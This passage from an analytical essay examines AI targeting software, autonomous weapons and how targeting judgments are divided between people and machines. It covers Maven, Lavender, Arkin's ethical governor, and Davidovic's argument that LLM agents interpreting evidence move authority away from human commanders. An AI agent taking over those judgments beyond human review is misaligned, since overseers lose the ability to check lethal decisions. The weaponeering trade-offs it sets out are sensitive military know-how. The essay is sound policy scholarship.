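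Whether analysts or Lavender identified people as militants depends on whose account is right. If analysts examined each name independently, the software only suggested who might be a militant, but if they approved names in 20 seconds each, the software in effect made the identification.

Maven probably influences the judgment about what a weapon will do, because recommending a munition implies that it suits the target. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* lists suitable ordnance among the factors used to make recommendations. Maven also affects the forecast of civilian harm, at least by showing users where civilians and no-strike zones are.

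None of the systems is known to decide whether civilian harm is acceptable. This offers limited reassurance, because a person who sets a limit or a value beforehand makes an evaluative judgment that the software then applies without accounting for the circumstances of each case. Assignment software leaves the most judgments to people, who supply the targets, values and probabilities. It still affects whether a target is attacked, because it may assign no weapon to it, as happened with the second threat when the values were 30 and 1.

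### How rankings and defaults steer a decision

A person who formally decides usually chooses from a list that somebody else has prepared. Suppose a program offers three ways to attack a target, and all the figures are accurate:

| Option | Minutes until the attack | Chance of success | Forecast civilian casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.85 | 3 |
| B | 12 | 0.80 | 1 |
| C | 40 | 0.75 | 0 |

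The program lists A first if it sorts by speed or by chance of success, and C first if it sorts by forecast harm. A commander with an hour might compare all three, but one with a minute will probably focus on the first, so the designer who chose the sort order has influenced the attack without knowing anything about the target.

Maven's demonstrations compare constraints that, according to CSIS, include time, distance and fuel. All three concern how quickly and easily a force can attack. Users can see civilian populations elsewhere in the interface, but information they have to look for is likely to have less effect than a column that sorts the list.

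A single overall score hides even more. The designer must decide how many minutes of delay one expected casualty is worth, but the user sees only that A scored 81 and B scored 79. A ranking also makes small differences look meaningful. It places one option above the other even though the chances of success for A and B differ by 0.05, which is well within the error of most estimates.

Wood and colleagues list framing effects among the dangers of decision-support systems, since people may choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. For example, a system could describe the same attack with "an 85% chance of success" or with "three civilians expected to die." Wood and colleagues also list action bias, the tendency to prefer doing something to doing nothing. A system that offers three attacks encourages this bias if it doesn't also offer "do not attack" as an option.

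Defaults influence decisions by making the alternatives take more effort. If the program has already selected option A, accepting it takes one click, while choosing another may mean opening a menu and typing a reason. That extra effort adds up over fifty decisions. If 20 people shared 1,000 recommendations an hour equally, each would have 72 seconds per recommendation, and someone who spent three minutes questioning one would fall 108 seconds behind.

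Staff officers have always steered commanders in similar ways. Planners asked for weaponeering solutions ranked by effectiveness long before Maven existed, and a briefer can play down an option by putting it on the last slide. But a commander can ask the briefer why it came last, and briefers differ in their habits. A sort order in shared software could steer more than 100,000 users toward the same options, and most of them would have no way to ask why those options came first.

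Designers can use the same influence to protect civilians. A program could support the legal duty to minimise civilian harm by listing the least harmful workable option first and requiring users to give a reason for choosing a more harmful one. The program would still influence their choice, but toward a goal that somebody had chosen openly.

A military could measure the effect of sort order in an exercise by giving half the officers the list sorted by speed and the other half the same list sorted by forecast harm. If nearly everyone in both groups picked the top option, the sort order would largely be determining their choices.

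## Weapons that complete the judgment after launch

An officer using a decision-support system can still look at a particular target before approving an attack on it, but someone who activates an autonomous weapon system may have no particular target to examine. The disarmament group Article 36, in its *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024*, says the key feature of such weapons is that sensor processing determines the exact object, time and place of a strike after people have made their last decision.

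The weaponeer therefore has to estimate the weapon's effects across a class of possible encounters, rather than on one known target in known surroundings. An average over that class may be wrong for every target the weapon meets, as with the earlier weapon that did well in open country and badly among buildings.

Such an average helps a planner decide how many weapons to buy or launch, but it is much less useful for judging harm to civilians. Suppose a weapon searches for rocket launchers. In nine out of ten possible encounters nobody is near the launcher, and in the tenth there are ten civilians beside it. The average is one casualty per encounter. A commander might accept one casualty for a launcher but refuse ten, and if the target were known, the staff would try to find out which case it was. A commander who activates the autonomous weapon approves all ten encounters together, including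 the one he or she would have refused.

The chain of probabilities also gets longer, because a target has to be in the area and the weapon has to recognise it. The weapon can fail in a new way, by identifying something else as the target.

### Choices before and after activation

An autonomous weapon recognises targets using a target profile, the set of sensor readings that it treats as a target. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) gives examples such as the shape, heat signature, speed and direction of a type of military vehicle. A profile can contain only what a sensor can measure, so it can describe a lorry's shape and temperature but not whether the people in the back are soldiers or civilians.

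Real readings never fit a profile perfectly, so someone must also set a match threshold, which is how close the fit must be before the weapon attacks. People make some of these choices months or years before an attack and others just before it.

| Stage | Typical choices |
|---|---|
| Design and preparation | Sensors, target profiles, match threshold, warhead, conditions for breaking off an attack |
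| Activation | Search area, duration, number of engagements, which stored profiles to use |
| After activation, by the weapon | Which object to strike, when and where, and which to strike first if several match |

The boundaries between the stages can move. Sari's legal study *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) describes the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb that can recognise types of target. A pilot normally assigns it a particular target. Its maker says the user's policy determines whether it may attack something else if it can't find that target. But users can set only the limits the designers have provided, so a commander can restrict a search to twenty minutes only if the weapon accepts a time limit.

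When a known target is close to houses, weaponeers can normally recommend a smaller weapon. An autonomous weapon's warhead is chosen before launch, so if the weapon finds its target close to houses, it can only attack with that warhead or not attack.

### Harpy and Phalanx

The Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries, is a loitering munition, a weapon that flies around an area looking for a target, in this case an air-defence radar, and then dives into it. According to the maker's description, which Sari summarises, users program the Harpy to fly to a defined area, where it circles and compares any radar signal it detects with a stored library of hostile systems. It attacks the transmitter if the signal matches, but breaks off if the radar stops transmitting before impact.

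A force can launch a Harpy without knowing where any radar is. Saxon (2016) pointed out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law* that the last human decision is therefore the decision to launch. Harpy's manufacturer told Saxon in 2015 that a person was always involved in acquiring targets and that the loitering mode did not exist in current systems. But its publicity at the time described a weapon that loitered for hours and autonomously detected and destroyed radars, and the product description that Sari consulted in 2026 is similar.

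The Harpy's target profile is unusually good because the signal it looks for is also what makes the object a military target. Few civilian objects transmit like a hostile air-defence radar. But the signal doesn't show what is around the radar, which could be empty desert or a block of flats.

Whether a Harpy attack counts as a success also depends on the damage criterion. If the radar's crew switch it off to save it, the Harpy has destroyed nothing, but the radar can't guide missiles while it is off. An analyst would call that a failure if the aim was to destroy the radar and a temporary success if the aim was to silence it.

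Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that defends a ship against missiles and aircraft at close range. It entered service in 1980, and more than twenty countries have adopted it. The US Navy, quoted by Saxon, says it can search for, detect, evaluate, track and engage targets, and assess kills, by itself. In this sense it is as autonomous as the Harpy, but the range of objects it might encounter is much narrower. The gun protects only the space around its own ship, and an object flying fast at a warship is rarely civilian.

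Supervision also differs. The ICRC notes that operators of close-in defences can cancel or suspend an attack. Militaries automated these systems because an incoming missile may leave people too little time to respond, so an operator who can stop the gun may still not have time to check each target. Defensive systems have also hit the wrong targets, as when American Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

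Governments don't agree on whether Phalanx selects its targets. In 2018 the United Kingdom suggested that Phalanx could detect targets using parameters that people had set but could not select them by its own reasoning. The United States rejects definitions based on how sophisticated a machine's reasoning is and asks whether people rely on the weapon to select and engage targets. The American approach is more useful for estimating lethality, because a simple program that picks the wrong aircraft does as much damage as a sophisticated one.

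### Drones in Ukraine and Libya

Terminal autonomy means software controls the last part of a weapon's flight. By 2025, both sides in the war in Ukraine were using drones with this ability. In the basic version, a pilot finds a target on the drone's camera and locks on to it, and the software then steers the drone to the target even if jamming cuts the radio link.

A drone used this way usually falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon system. According to Sari, the June 2026 draft from the UN expert group in Geneva excludes a weapon if the people planning or carrying out the attack determine the specific target. The staff can make an ordinary lethality estimate, since somebody has seen the object and its surroundings. After the link is lost, the software may still switch to a similar vehicle nearby, or a civilian may walk up to the target.

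The drone would become an autonomous weapon if its users let it attack any vehicle that matched a profile. This change might require no new hardware, so outsiders would struggle to tell from wreckage or video which kind of attack had occurred. That is one reason to be cautious about claims that drones in Ukraine already choose their own targets. According to ICTJ's *UN and Red Cross Step Up Call for International Rules* (2026), a reposted news report, the UN and the Red Cross had not confirmed any use of autonomous weapons on the battlefield when they renewed their call for rules in August 2026. But the ICRC's paper states that armed forces already use such weapons against missiles, radars and warships, so the news report probably refers only to newer weapons that search for people or ordinary vehicles.

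An earlier case from Libya is also uncertain. A UN panel reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones with a "fire, forget and find" capability were used against retreating forces in March 2020. Sari observes that even if the account is accurate, it doesn't show that the drones carried out the whole process of developing and validating a target.

### Why area and duration matter

Suppose a weapon searches for military lorries and wrongly matches 1% of the civilian vehicles it examines to its target profile. If these errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong match among n civilian vehicles is 1 − 0.99^n, which is about 18% for 20 vehicles and 87% for 200.

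How many vehicles the weapon examines depends on where and for how long it searches. If 20 civilian vehicles an hour pass through the area, a one-hour search carries the 18% risk. A ten-hour search, or a one-hour search of ten such areas, carries the 87% risk, which is nearly five times as high even though the weapon is equally accurate.

A 1% false-match rate also doesn't mean 1% of strikes will be wrong. Suppose there are two military lorries in the area and the weapon recognises each with a probability of 0.9. On average, it will make 1.8 correct matches.

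| Civilian vehicles examined | Chance of at least one wrong match | Average number of wrong matches | Wrong matches as a share of all matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 0.2 | 10% |
| 200 | 87% | 2 | 53% |
| 2,000 | Almost 100% | 20 | 92% |

With 200 civilian vehicles, a match is slightly more likely to be wrong than right. If the military lorries have already left, every match is wrong. A commander who sees only the 1% figure could easily miss this, because the values in the last column depend as much on the traffic as on the weapon.

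Limiting the number of engagements caps the damage a weapon can do. A weapon that may strike only once can't hit a second civilian vehicle, but it could still hit one civilian vehicle instead of a lorry full of soldiers.

Designers can reduce wrong matches by raising the match threshold. Suppose a stricter threshold cuts the false-match rate to 0.1% but the weapon then recognises only 60% of military lorries. The chance of a wrong match among 200 civilian vehicles falls to 18%, the same as for 20 vehicles under the old threshold. The force misses some military lorries whether it raises the threshold or shortens the search. Deciding how many it should miss to spare a civilian vehicle is an evaluative judgment, even if an engineer makes it while adjusting software.

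Article 36 argues that restricting the types of target may also reduce the number of civilian vehicles that happen to fit a profile.

The calculation assumes that each civilian vehicle has the same small chance of matching, but real mistakes are likely to cluster. For example, the weapon might almost always mistake one model of civilian truck for a military lorry. If that model made up 1% of the traffic in the tests, a convoy of 20 such trucks would produce about 20 wrong matches instead of the 0.2 calculated. The ICRC gives a similar example, in which a weapon is meant to strike utility trucks that soldiers have taken over but finds the same kind of truck carrying fleeing civilians. Sending more weapons with the same profile would repeat the error.

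A long search also gives the collateral damage estimate more time to go out of date.

### Whether a commander can verify a target in advance

Sari divides the Article 57 duty to verify that a target is military into four elements and asks who performs each when a weapon selects its own target. He compares a weapon like the Harpy with a hypothetical one based on the SPICE-250, which searches for several types of vehicle using features it has learned from data.

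| Element | What it involves | Harpy-like weapon | Weapon with learned profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Collecting evidence about the object and the situation | People before launch, then the weapon's sensor | The same |
| Reliability assessment | Judging how far to trust that evidence | People set the required confidence and the weapon applies it | The same |
| Legal characterisation | Deciding whether the object is a lawful target | People, for the whole category | People, unless the weapon can change its own profiles |
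| Individuation | Confirming that the object about to be struck is a lawful target of the intended kind | The weapon | The weapon, which must also track the object until it strikes |

The second weapon does more of the verification than the Harpy, but less reliably. The Harpy detects the hostile signal itself, while the second weapon relies on learned features as proxies for what matters legally. It can therefore identify individual targets only as well as those features match the real category.

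Sari argues that nobody can complete the duty at activation, because it concerns the particular object the weapon will strike, which has to be identified later. Deciding that rocket launchers are military objectives doesn't establish that the thing under the sensor is a rocket launcher and not a lorry. He applies the same reasoning to proportionality, since nobody can weigh the civilian harm against the military advantage without knowing what the target is and what surrounds it.

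In his view, a force has three ways to deal with the duties that remain. The weapon can send its sensor data to a person who makes the assessment, which takes time. It can make the assessment itself, but current systems are not good enough at proportionality. Or its designers can make it break off the attack whenever it detects civilians or civilian objects nearby, which requires less advanced technology but makes the weapon much less useful.

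The opposing view is that a commander can make the legal judgments beforehand by setting tight limits. The ICRC holds that people must determine whether an attack is lawful and can't delegate this to a machine. Because nobody intervenes after activation, they must decide at activation whether every strike that could happen anywhere in the area while the weapon is active would be lawful, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. The ICRC treats each strike as an attack that begins at activation, and points out that the treaty rules on mines similarly apply from the moment a mine is laid.

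This is possible only if little can change between activation and strike. The ICRC therefore wants a treaty to limit such weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A warship will still be a military objective three hours later, but a civilian lorry that soldiers borrowed may no longer be one because they have returned it.

Sari replies that the ICRC's position would make every autonomous weapon unlawful, which neither the ICRC nor most states believe. Under that position, only people may make the legal determinations, but nobody can verify a particular object before the weapon finds it. He would rather give up the rule against delegation. Article 57 specifies what commanders must achieve, and in his reading it doesn't forbid them to use a machine to do so. He thinks that, other things being equal, people must verify the target if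 they can feasibly do it with more confidence than the machine. But if waiting for a person would destroy the military advantage, he would allow a sufficiently capable weapon to do all the verification.

The ICRC reasonably argues that not knowing which object the weapon will strike matters much less if the limits are so tight that everything in the area that could match the target profile is a lawful target. This argument works well for a ship's gun on the open sea. It works less well for proportionality, because a tank is a lawful target wherever it is, but the number of civilians living near it varies.

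The two views differ most over cases like the invented search for lorries. The ICRC regards an attack as indiscriminate if the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger strikes. It gives no figure, but the 87% chance of a wrong match with 200 civilian vehicles in the search surely meets that description, and the 18% chance with 20 probably does. Sari would ask whether the weapon can verify each lorry to the required standard, which he shows varies by country. Norway requires that the target is more likely than not to be lawful, while France and Spain require reasonable certainty. With 200 civilian vehicles, 53% of the matches are wrong, so the weapon fails even the Norwegian test. With 20, 90% of the matches are right, so it passes that test, but whether 90% amounts to reasonable certainty is debatable. The result depends on how many civilian vehicles are in the search, so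 even on Sari's view somebody has to limit the area and duration before launch.

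## Ways to divide the judgments between people and machines

Sari and the ICRC mainly disagree about who may judge whether an attack on a particular object is lawful. An attack involves more than that judgment, and each of the six judgments could be assigned to a person, a machine or both. Engineers call this kind of choice "function allocation", and they were debating it long before diplomats began to discuss autonomous weapons.

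### From Fitts's list to levels of automation

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited an American report on air traffic control that compared people and machines on eleven abilities. People were better at detecting faint lights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, remembering large amounts of information for a long time, reasoning from particular cases to general rules, and exercising judgment. Machines were better at responding quickly and with great force, repeating routine tasks, storing information briefly and then erasing it, calculating, and doing many things at once.

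The obvious way to use the Fitts list is to give each task to whichever does it better, person or machine. A computer would do the arithmetic of a lethality estimate, and a commander would decide whether to attack. But parts of the list are out of date, since computers now store far more than anyone can remember. De Winter and Dodou (2011) point out in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* that Fitts's group had warned that nobody could foresee what machines would be able to do.

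A critic named Jordan raised a deeper problem in 1963. If engineers describe people in the same terms as machines, they can in principle always build a machine that does better, which leaves people with no tasks. Fitts had already accepted much of this in 1962, when he wrote that failing to build such a machine only showed how little psychologists knew. The argument is good for estimating what a weapon will do but much weaker for judging proportionality, because when two officers disagree over whether five civilian deaths are excessive, no measurement would show which of them had judged better.

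Other critics, such as Dekker and Woods, object that a machine changes the work it leaves to people. An analyst who used to search video for vehicles, and now checks the boxes a program draws around possible ones, has a different job and can make different mistakes. De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a rough theory of which tasks people automate, not as a guide for designers. If they are right, armed forces will tend to automate a judgment once a machine can make it faster or more cheaply, whether or not anyone has considered if it should be automated.

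The list assigns each task entirely to either people or machines. In 1978 the engineers Sheridan and Verplank proposed a ten-level scale, from level 1, where the person does everything, to level 10, where the computer decides and acts without regard to the person. In the usual version, the computer suggests one option at level 4, carries it out if the person approves at level 5, and gives the person a limited time to veto it before acting at level 6.

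Levels 5 and 6 differ in what happens when nobody responds. Suppose a program proposes 100 attacks and the operator is too busy to look at 30 of them. Those 30 attacks don't happen at level 5 but go ahead at level 6.

A single level of automation can't describe a system that does several things. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore divided the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer sets a level for each stage. A targeting program might be highly automated in the first two stages, offer a short list in the third and leave the fourth to people. The designer then considers how these settings would affect people's workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill. Next, the designer considers the machine's reliability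 and the consequences of a mistake.

The human-factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that models of this type describe how operators behave in complex systems, and want research to move closer to real working conditions. The model also doesn't separate factual questions from evaluative ones, a gap that matters particularly for lethal force. The stage of choosing an action includes judging both which weapon is most likely to work and whether the expected harm is acceptable, so a designer who sets one level of automation for the whole stage automates both judgments to the same degree.

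### What "in the loop" leaves out

Public debate mostly uses a simpler vocabulary. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) explains the two main terms. With a person "in the loop", the machine does a task and then waits for the person to act before continuing. With a person "on the loop", the machine can sense, decide and act by itself, but a person supervises it and can stop it. Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, gives the Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems in their automatic modes as examples of "on the loop". People usually describe a weapon with neither arrangement as having the human "out of the loop". Work adds that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not require either arrangement, although some readers think it does.

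These labels describe what happens at one point in an attack, usually the last. Suppose that in one system an analyst watches a building for a week, a program calculates which weapon would destroy it, and an officer weighs the harm and orders the attack. In another, software finds the building, forecasts the harm and picks the weapon, and an officer clicks "approve". Both systems have a person in the loop, but people make five of the six judgments in the first and perhaps only one in the second.

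The label "out of the loop" can also make a weapon sound less controlled than it is. Work describes CAPTOR, an American deep-water mine from 1979 that, once active, listened for enemy submarines and released a torpedo at them without further human involvement. But it had few ways to hit the wrong target, because people had chosen a setting with no civilian objects, the mine ignored surface ships, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were.

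Joseph Chapa, an Air Force officer quoted in *A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), argues that whether a human is in the loop "depends upon where we draw the loop". A more informative description would state who makes each judgment, when, and what happens if that person does nothing.

### Four designs

The table applies the six judgments to four common designs. Real systems often combine them.

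| Judgment | Machine calculates, person decides | Machine recommends, person approves | Person sets limits, machine acts | Machine may only veto or warn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the target is | Person | Machine proposes, person confirms | Person defines the category, machine identifies each object | Person, but the machine may object |
| What effect is wanted | Person | Person, sometimes through a default setting | Person, before launch | Person |
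| What the weapon will do | Machine, from inputs that people supply | Machine | Staff, before launch, for a range of possible encounters | Staff, with the machine checking |
| What harm civilians will suffer | Machine, from inputs that people supply | Machine | Staff, for the whole area and period | Staff, with the machine checking |
| Whether that harm is acceptable | Person | Person, but a ranking may suggest an answer | Person, for every possible strike at once | Person, who may also set a limit for the machine to enforce |
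| Whether to attack | Person | Person, by accepting or rejecting | Machine, within the limits | Person, unless the machine vetoes it |

In the first two designs a person makes the final decision, but in the second the machine chooses what that person considers. Experiments can show how well people in that position catch a machine's mistakes.

The third design is older than autonomous weapons. *Machines Under Command*, an opinion article in The American Mind, notes that armed forces already use three "weapons control statuses". Under "weapons hold", a unit may fire only in self-defence or on a specific order. Under "weapons tight", it may fire only at targets positively identified as hostile, and under "weapons free", at any target not positively identified as friendly. The article proposes applying these statuses to autonomous weapons, with looser ones at open sea and "weapons hold" in a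 crowded city, where a person would authorise each attack.

This would give commanders a familiar way to set limits, and a named officer would have chosen them. But the statuses mainly control how sure a unit must be about its target. "Weapons tight" would permit firing at a tank positively identified as hostile even if it were beside a block of flats, so somebody would still need to set a separate limit on harm to civilians.

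In the fourth design, the machine can prevent an attack but never start one. Suppose a staff proposes 100 attacks, of which 10 are on the wrong target, and an officer rejects 6 of those 10 and approves everything else. A checking program then flags half of the 4 remaining mistakes and, wrongly, 10% of the 90 sound attacks. This cuts the number of mistaken attacks from 4 to 2, but only 2 of the program's 11 warnings are correct, so a busy officer may soon learn to ignore them. The program also needs different evidence from the officer's, because if both use the same wrong report about who is in a building, it may catch none of the 4.

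### Arkin's ethical governor

The best-known attempt to build legal limits into a weapon is the "ethical governor" of the roboticist Ronald Arkin. Arkin, Ulam and Duncan (2009), in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, describe a prototype that they tested in simulation. They named it after the governor on a steam engine, which keeps the engine's speed within safe bounds. It sits between the program that controls a robot and the parts that carry out its commands, and works as follows:

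1. The control program proposes an attack. The governor considers it only if the robot has authority to use lethal force, there is a military need, and somebody has accepted responsibility.
2. The governor turns sensor readings and mission data into statements such as "the target is near a medical facility". It also checks whether the target's identity is certain enough, using a threshold that people set before the mission.
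3. It compares these statements with a list of prohibitions from the law of war and the rules of engagement. One violation is enough to block the attack.
4. It looks for a rule that requires the attack. If there isn't one, it blocks the attack, so the robot never fires merely because it may.
5. It searches for a weapon and a release position that keep civilian harm within an acceptable level.
6. It either lets the attack proceed in that form or blocks it and reports which rule was the obstacle.

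In the fifth step, the governor chooses the weapon and release position as well as deciding whether the robot may attack. It starts with the weapon most likely to be effective and tries every release position from which that weapon would neutralise the target. It discards any position that would break a prohibition, for example by damaging a hospital. For the others, it estimates casualties and damage to buildings, and keeps the position with the lowest total. It then checks a table to see whether that much harm is acceptable given the target's military necessity, which people rate from 1 to 5. If the harm is too high, the governor moves to a less effective weapon and searches again. If no weapon passes, the robot does not attack.

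In the prototype's table, which Arkin and his co-authors call purely hypothetical, a rating of 1 permits no collateral damage, 2 permits a low level, 3 and 4 permit a medium level, and 5 permits a high level.

Arkin and his co-authors give two examples. In the first, a simulated drone finds enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocks the attack because a cemetery counts as a cultural landmark. In the second, an enemy convoy is close to a hospital, a block of flats and a parked taxi. The governor permits the attack after finding a release position that spares both buildings, although the attack might kill the people in the taxi.

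The search does not always minimise civilian harm because, as published, it stops at the first weapon that passes the table. Suppose a target has a rating of 5, the most effective weapon would kill eight civilians, and a slightly less effective one would kill none. If eight deaths count as "high" harm, the table permits them, and the program does not check the second weapon. Comparing all the weapons before choosing would fix this, but someone would then have to decide how much effectiveness to give up to prevent those eight deaths.

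That decision illustrates a more general objection, that the governor can't start until people have put the evaluative judgments into numbers. They have to rate the target's importance, decide where "low" harm ends and "medium" begins, and set how damage to a building weighs against a casualty. In the convoy example, the target was rated 2. If it had been rated 1, the governor would have blocked the same attack because of the taxi. A person had therefore largely answered the hardest question, whether the convoy was worth those lives, before the drone took off and without knowing that there would be a taxi.

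Some philosophers think that even the factual steps can't be handled this way. Deveraux quotes Leonard Kahn, who holds that no algorithm can determine whether someone is a combatant, and Robert Sparrow, who argues that telling legitimate targets from illegitimate ones depends on context, often political. Arkin and his co-authors acknowledge that accurate identification is a major assumption of their work, though they expect it to become possible.

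If Arkin's published work contains a reply, it is that people are supposed to make the value judgments beforehand. In a paper for UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, he describes autonomy as delegating decisions to a machine that a human has programmed. Like a soldier, the robot gets its mission from somebody else, so a human is still in the loop "at the highest level". *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) adds a companion program that advises on responsibility before a mission starts.

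Arkin also compares robots with soldiers rather than with an ideal. He writes, in a passage quoted in Tufts University course slides, that he does not expect an unmanned system to be perfectly ethical in battle. His publisher, Routledge, claims in its summary of his book that the first steps towards building robots that behave more ethically than human soldiers are within reach.

The first part of this reply shows that the governor doesn't remove people's values from the attack, but not that a five-point rating from before the mission can replace a judgment about a particular taxi. The comparison with soldiers is most convincing for the prohibitions, because a soldier who deliberately shells a working hospital has plainly done wrong, and a program that reliably refused would do better. For proportionality, there is often no agreed answer to score the soldier or the program against.

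These works don't show that any armed force has used the governor. Arkin told the technology writer Hyman that researchers get little or no feedback after handing in such a project, and that only the Pentagon could say whether it would use his design.

### Five tests for allocating a judgment

The case for giving a judgment to a machine is easiest to assess when the judgment can be checked against outcomes. A force can fire a weapon at a test target and compare the result with the estimate. It can also check many identifications afterwards, though less reliably. Work argues that AI could reduce identification mistakes, because one analysis of the war in Afghanistan attributed about half of the civilian casualties caused by American forces to misidentified targets, and people made most of those misidentifications. People do make serious errors, but they were also making most of the identifications,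 so finding out whether machines would make fewer errors would require a trial in which both judged the same cases.

No later event shows whether a commander was right to accept an expected three deaths. A machine therefore can't build a record of being right about judgments that weigh lives. Its output can only reflect weights that somebody gave it or that it learned from past decisions, and past decisions are a poor standard if commanders were too willing to accept harm. This is a strong reason to leave such judgments to people, but it doesn't settle whether people must make them during the attack or may make them in advance.

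A shortage of time often forces people to make these judgments in advance. If a missile will hit a ship in 15 seconds and an officer needs 20 to check it, an officer who must approve each shot can't defend the ship in time. The officer can still decide beforehand what the ship's gun may fire at and when to switch it on. A shortage of time is a weaker argument for automation when the enemy hasn't caused it, and attackers can often choose how fast to work. A staff that wants to strike 300 buildings in a day may not have time to examine each one properly, but it could strike fewer.

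The commander and the weapon may also have different information. A commander may know that a ceasefire starts at noon, which no sensor on the weapon can detect. The weapon may detect a bus that arrived after the last report, which the commander can't see if the radio link is down. In that case, it makes sense to let the weapon break off the attack by itself. Keeping a person informed also has drawbacks. Work describes LOCAAS, an American weapon that would have searched an area for missile launchers. Pentagon leaders feared that it would attack the wrong things, especially in longer or wider searches. A data link could have kept an operator involved, but it would have made the weapon more expensive and given it new vulnerabilities. The Pentagon never fielded LOCAAS.

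The last test is whether somebody can undo a mistake. If a program wrongly lists a house as a target, an analyst can remove it from the list before the attack, but nobody can reverse a strike. A force that wrongly holds fire can often attack later, so letting a machine stop an attack is usually less dangerous than letting it start one. Missile defence is an exception, because holding fire may mean losing the ship and everyone aboard.

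These tests can conflict. Identifying a vehicle is a factual task that a force can check against outcomes, which is a reason to give it to a machine, but acting on a mistake is irreversible, which is a reason to have a person check the result. How much each test should matter depends on the setting. At CAPTOR's depth, the chance of killing a civilian by mistake was so low that irreversibility mattered little, but it would probably be decisive on a road with civilian traffic.

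### Deveraux's four pillars

American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Deveraux, writing for the US Army War College's research institute, complains that the policy uses the word "appropriate" nearly two dozen times without specifying what commanders must do. He proposes to define the requirement under four headings that cover the whole engagement, from design and training to the investigation afterwards, instead of by what an operator can do after activating a weapon.

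Certification would require the people who plan for and use autonomous weapons to qualify through coursework and simulated missions. Rules on authority would set which commanders may release which weapons, with the most controversial ones reserved for higher headquarters. He warns against holding that authority at such a high level that commanders could hardly ever use the weapons. Restrictions would limit the types of target and require staffs to complete a checklist, including the search area and how long the weapon may operate without human contact. Accountability would mean reporting and investigating unintended attacks, perhaps with a shared database like the one the Pentagon keeps for aviation accidents.

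The proposal would be much easier to enforce than a standard that relies on a word like "appropriate", because an inspector could check whether a staff had qualified and whether it had set a time limit. It also covers the choices made before launch that largely determine what an autonomous weapon will hit.

Its weakness is the claim that people are always in control because they design the weapons and give them missions. Deveraux wants to define the loop so broadly that no weapon could be outside human control. Even a weapon released over a city for a month would count as controlled, so the definition can't separate good arrangements from bad ones. The four pillars have to do that, and they may not be strict enough. He holds that if a trained and certified staff has planned a lawful attack, the requirement for human judgment is met. Sari would answer that the staff still hasn't verified the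 object the weapon will find. One of Deveraux's own examples is a weapon that looks for command posts by searching for tents with strong radio emissions. A relief agency's camp might fit that profile, and certification wouldn't help the staff at headquarters detect it.

### When software interprets the evidence

Deveraux relies on people doing the work before launch. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain*, argues that software may take over that work too. She is concerned with agents based on large language models. These programs receive a goal in ordinary language, plan the steps, use other tools and repeat the process until they mark the task as finished.

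Suppose a radar measures a vehicle at 45 miles an hour and a camera measures it at 38. Older software needs rules written in advance by programmers to combine the two readings. An agent could infer from the context that both sensors are probably tracking the same vehicle. It could also send a drone for another look, or lower the confidence it requires because it has a record of shade changing a vehicle's apparent colour last time.

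Davidovic identifies four useful features of such agents, and argues that each one moves authority away from people:

| Feature | What the agent can do | What people lose |
|---|---|---|
| Initiative | Task sensors and decide when to ask a person | Control over when somebody checks |
| Interpretation | Make sense of conflicting reports | The judgment about what the evidence means |
| Goal-directedness | Break an order into smaller goals and reorder them | Assurance that the commander's intention survives |
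| Dynamic memory | Use past events to reassess new ones | Knowledge of the background to a conclusion |

She then proposes, as a minimum standard, that human judgment must be part of how we would ordinarily explain why an attack happened. The choice of one target over another usually depends on how somebody combined and interpreted the intelligence. If an agent did that, she argues, human judgment at that step no longer explains the outcome, even if a person gave the final approval.

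She compares the approving officer to a prosecutor whose police contact reports that a witness saw someone who looked like the suspect nearby, and that the suspect has the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that proves his alibi. The prosecutor does decide to charge him, but the main explanation for the mistake is what the police contact left out.

One possible reply is that people also exercised judgment when they designed and tested the agent. Davidovic answers that an agent that keeps changing its plans and its memory produces results too remote from its developers' intentions to be explained by them. Another possible reply is that people could monitor the agent as it works. She thinks it makes too many choices too quickly for that, so a second agent would have to do the monitoring, and people would be judging whether the software was working properly instead of judging the evidence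 about the target.

Her argument is about what such agents would do, and she gives no measurements of their errors. She acknowledges that there is no public evidence that Lattice, the battle-management system from the defence company Anduril that she uses as an example, is built around such an agent. But the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for developing agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", so her scenario is not far-fetched.

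The prosecutor comparison proves less than it seems to, because the person who left out the evidence was human. Commanders have always depended on analysts who decide what to pass on, and nobody concludes that this makes the commanders' judgment empty. An agent differs in that its omissions may be too numerous and too hard to reconstruct for anyone to question it as they would question an analyst. A commander could still refuse an attack because it would kill ten civilians. That would be a real evaluative judgment, but the commander could make it only if the agent's summary included the ten civilians.

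Davidovic considers a ban on these uses unrealistic. She recommends better testing, limits on how far human judgment may be from the outcome, and some controls that the language model does not interpret. For example, when sources conflict about whether civilians are present, a fixed rule could send the conflict and the original reports to an analyst. Deveraux's checklist would need a similar control. Otherwise, a certified staff could complete every item using an agent's summary, and the record would suggest careful human planning even though the agent had done most of the interpreting.

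## Whether human review catches a machine's errors

Sending conflicting reports to an analyst helps only if the analyst works out which report is wrong. Most plans for keeping people in charge of lethal force rely on this kind of check, in which a person reviews a machine's answer.

Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. It can lead people to follow wrong advice, as when a reviewer approves a strike on a family home because software has labelled it a headquarters. It can also lead them to miss something the machine didn't flag, as when an officer doesn't look for civilians because no warning appeared.

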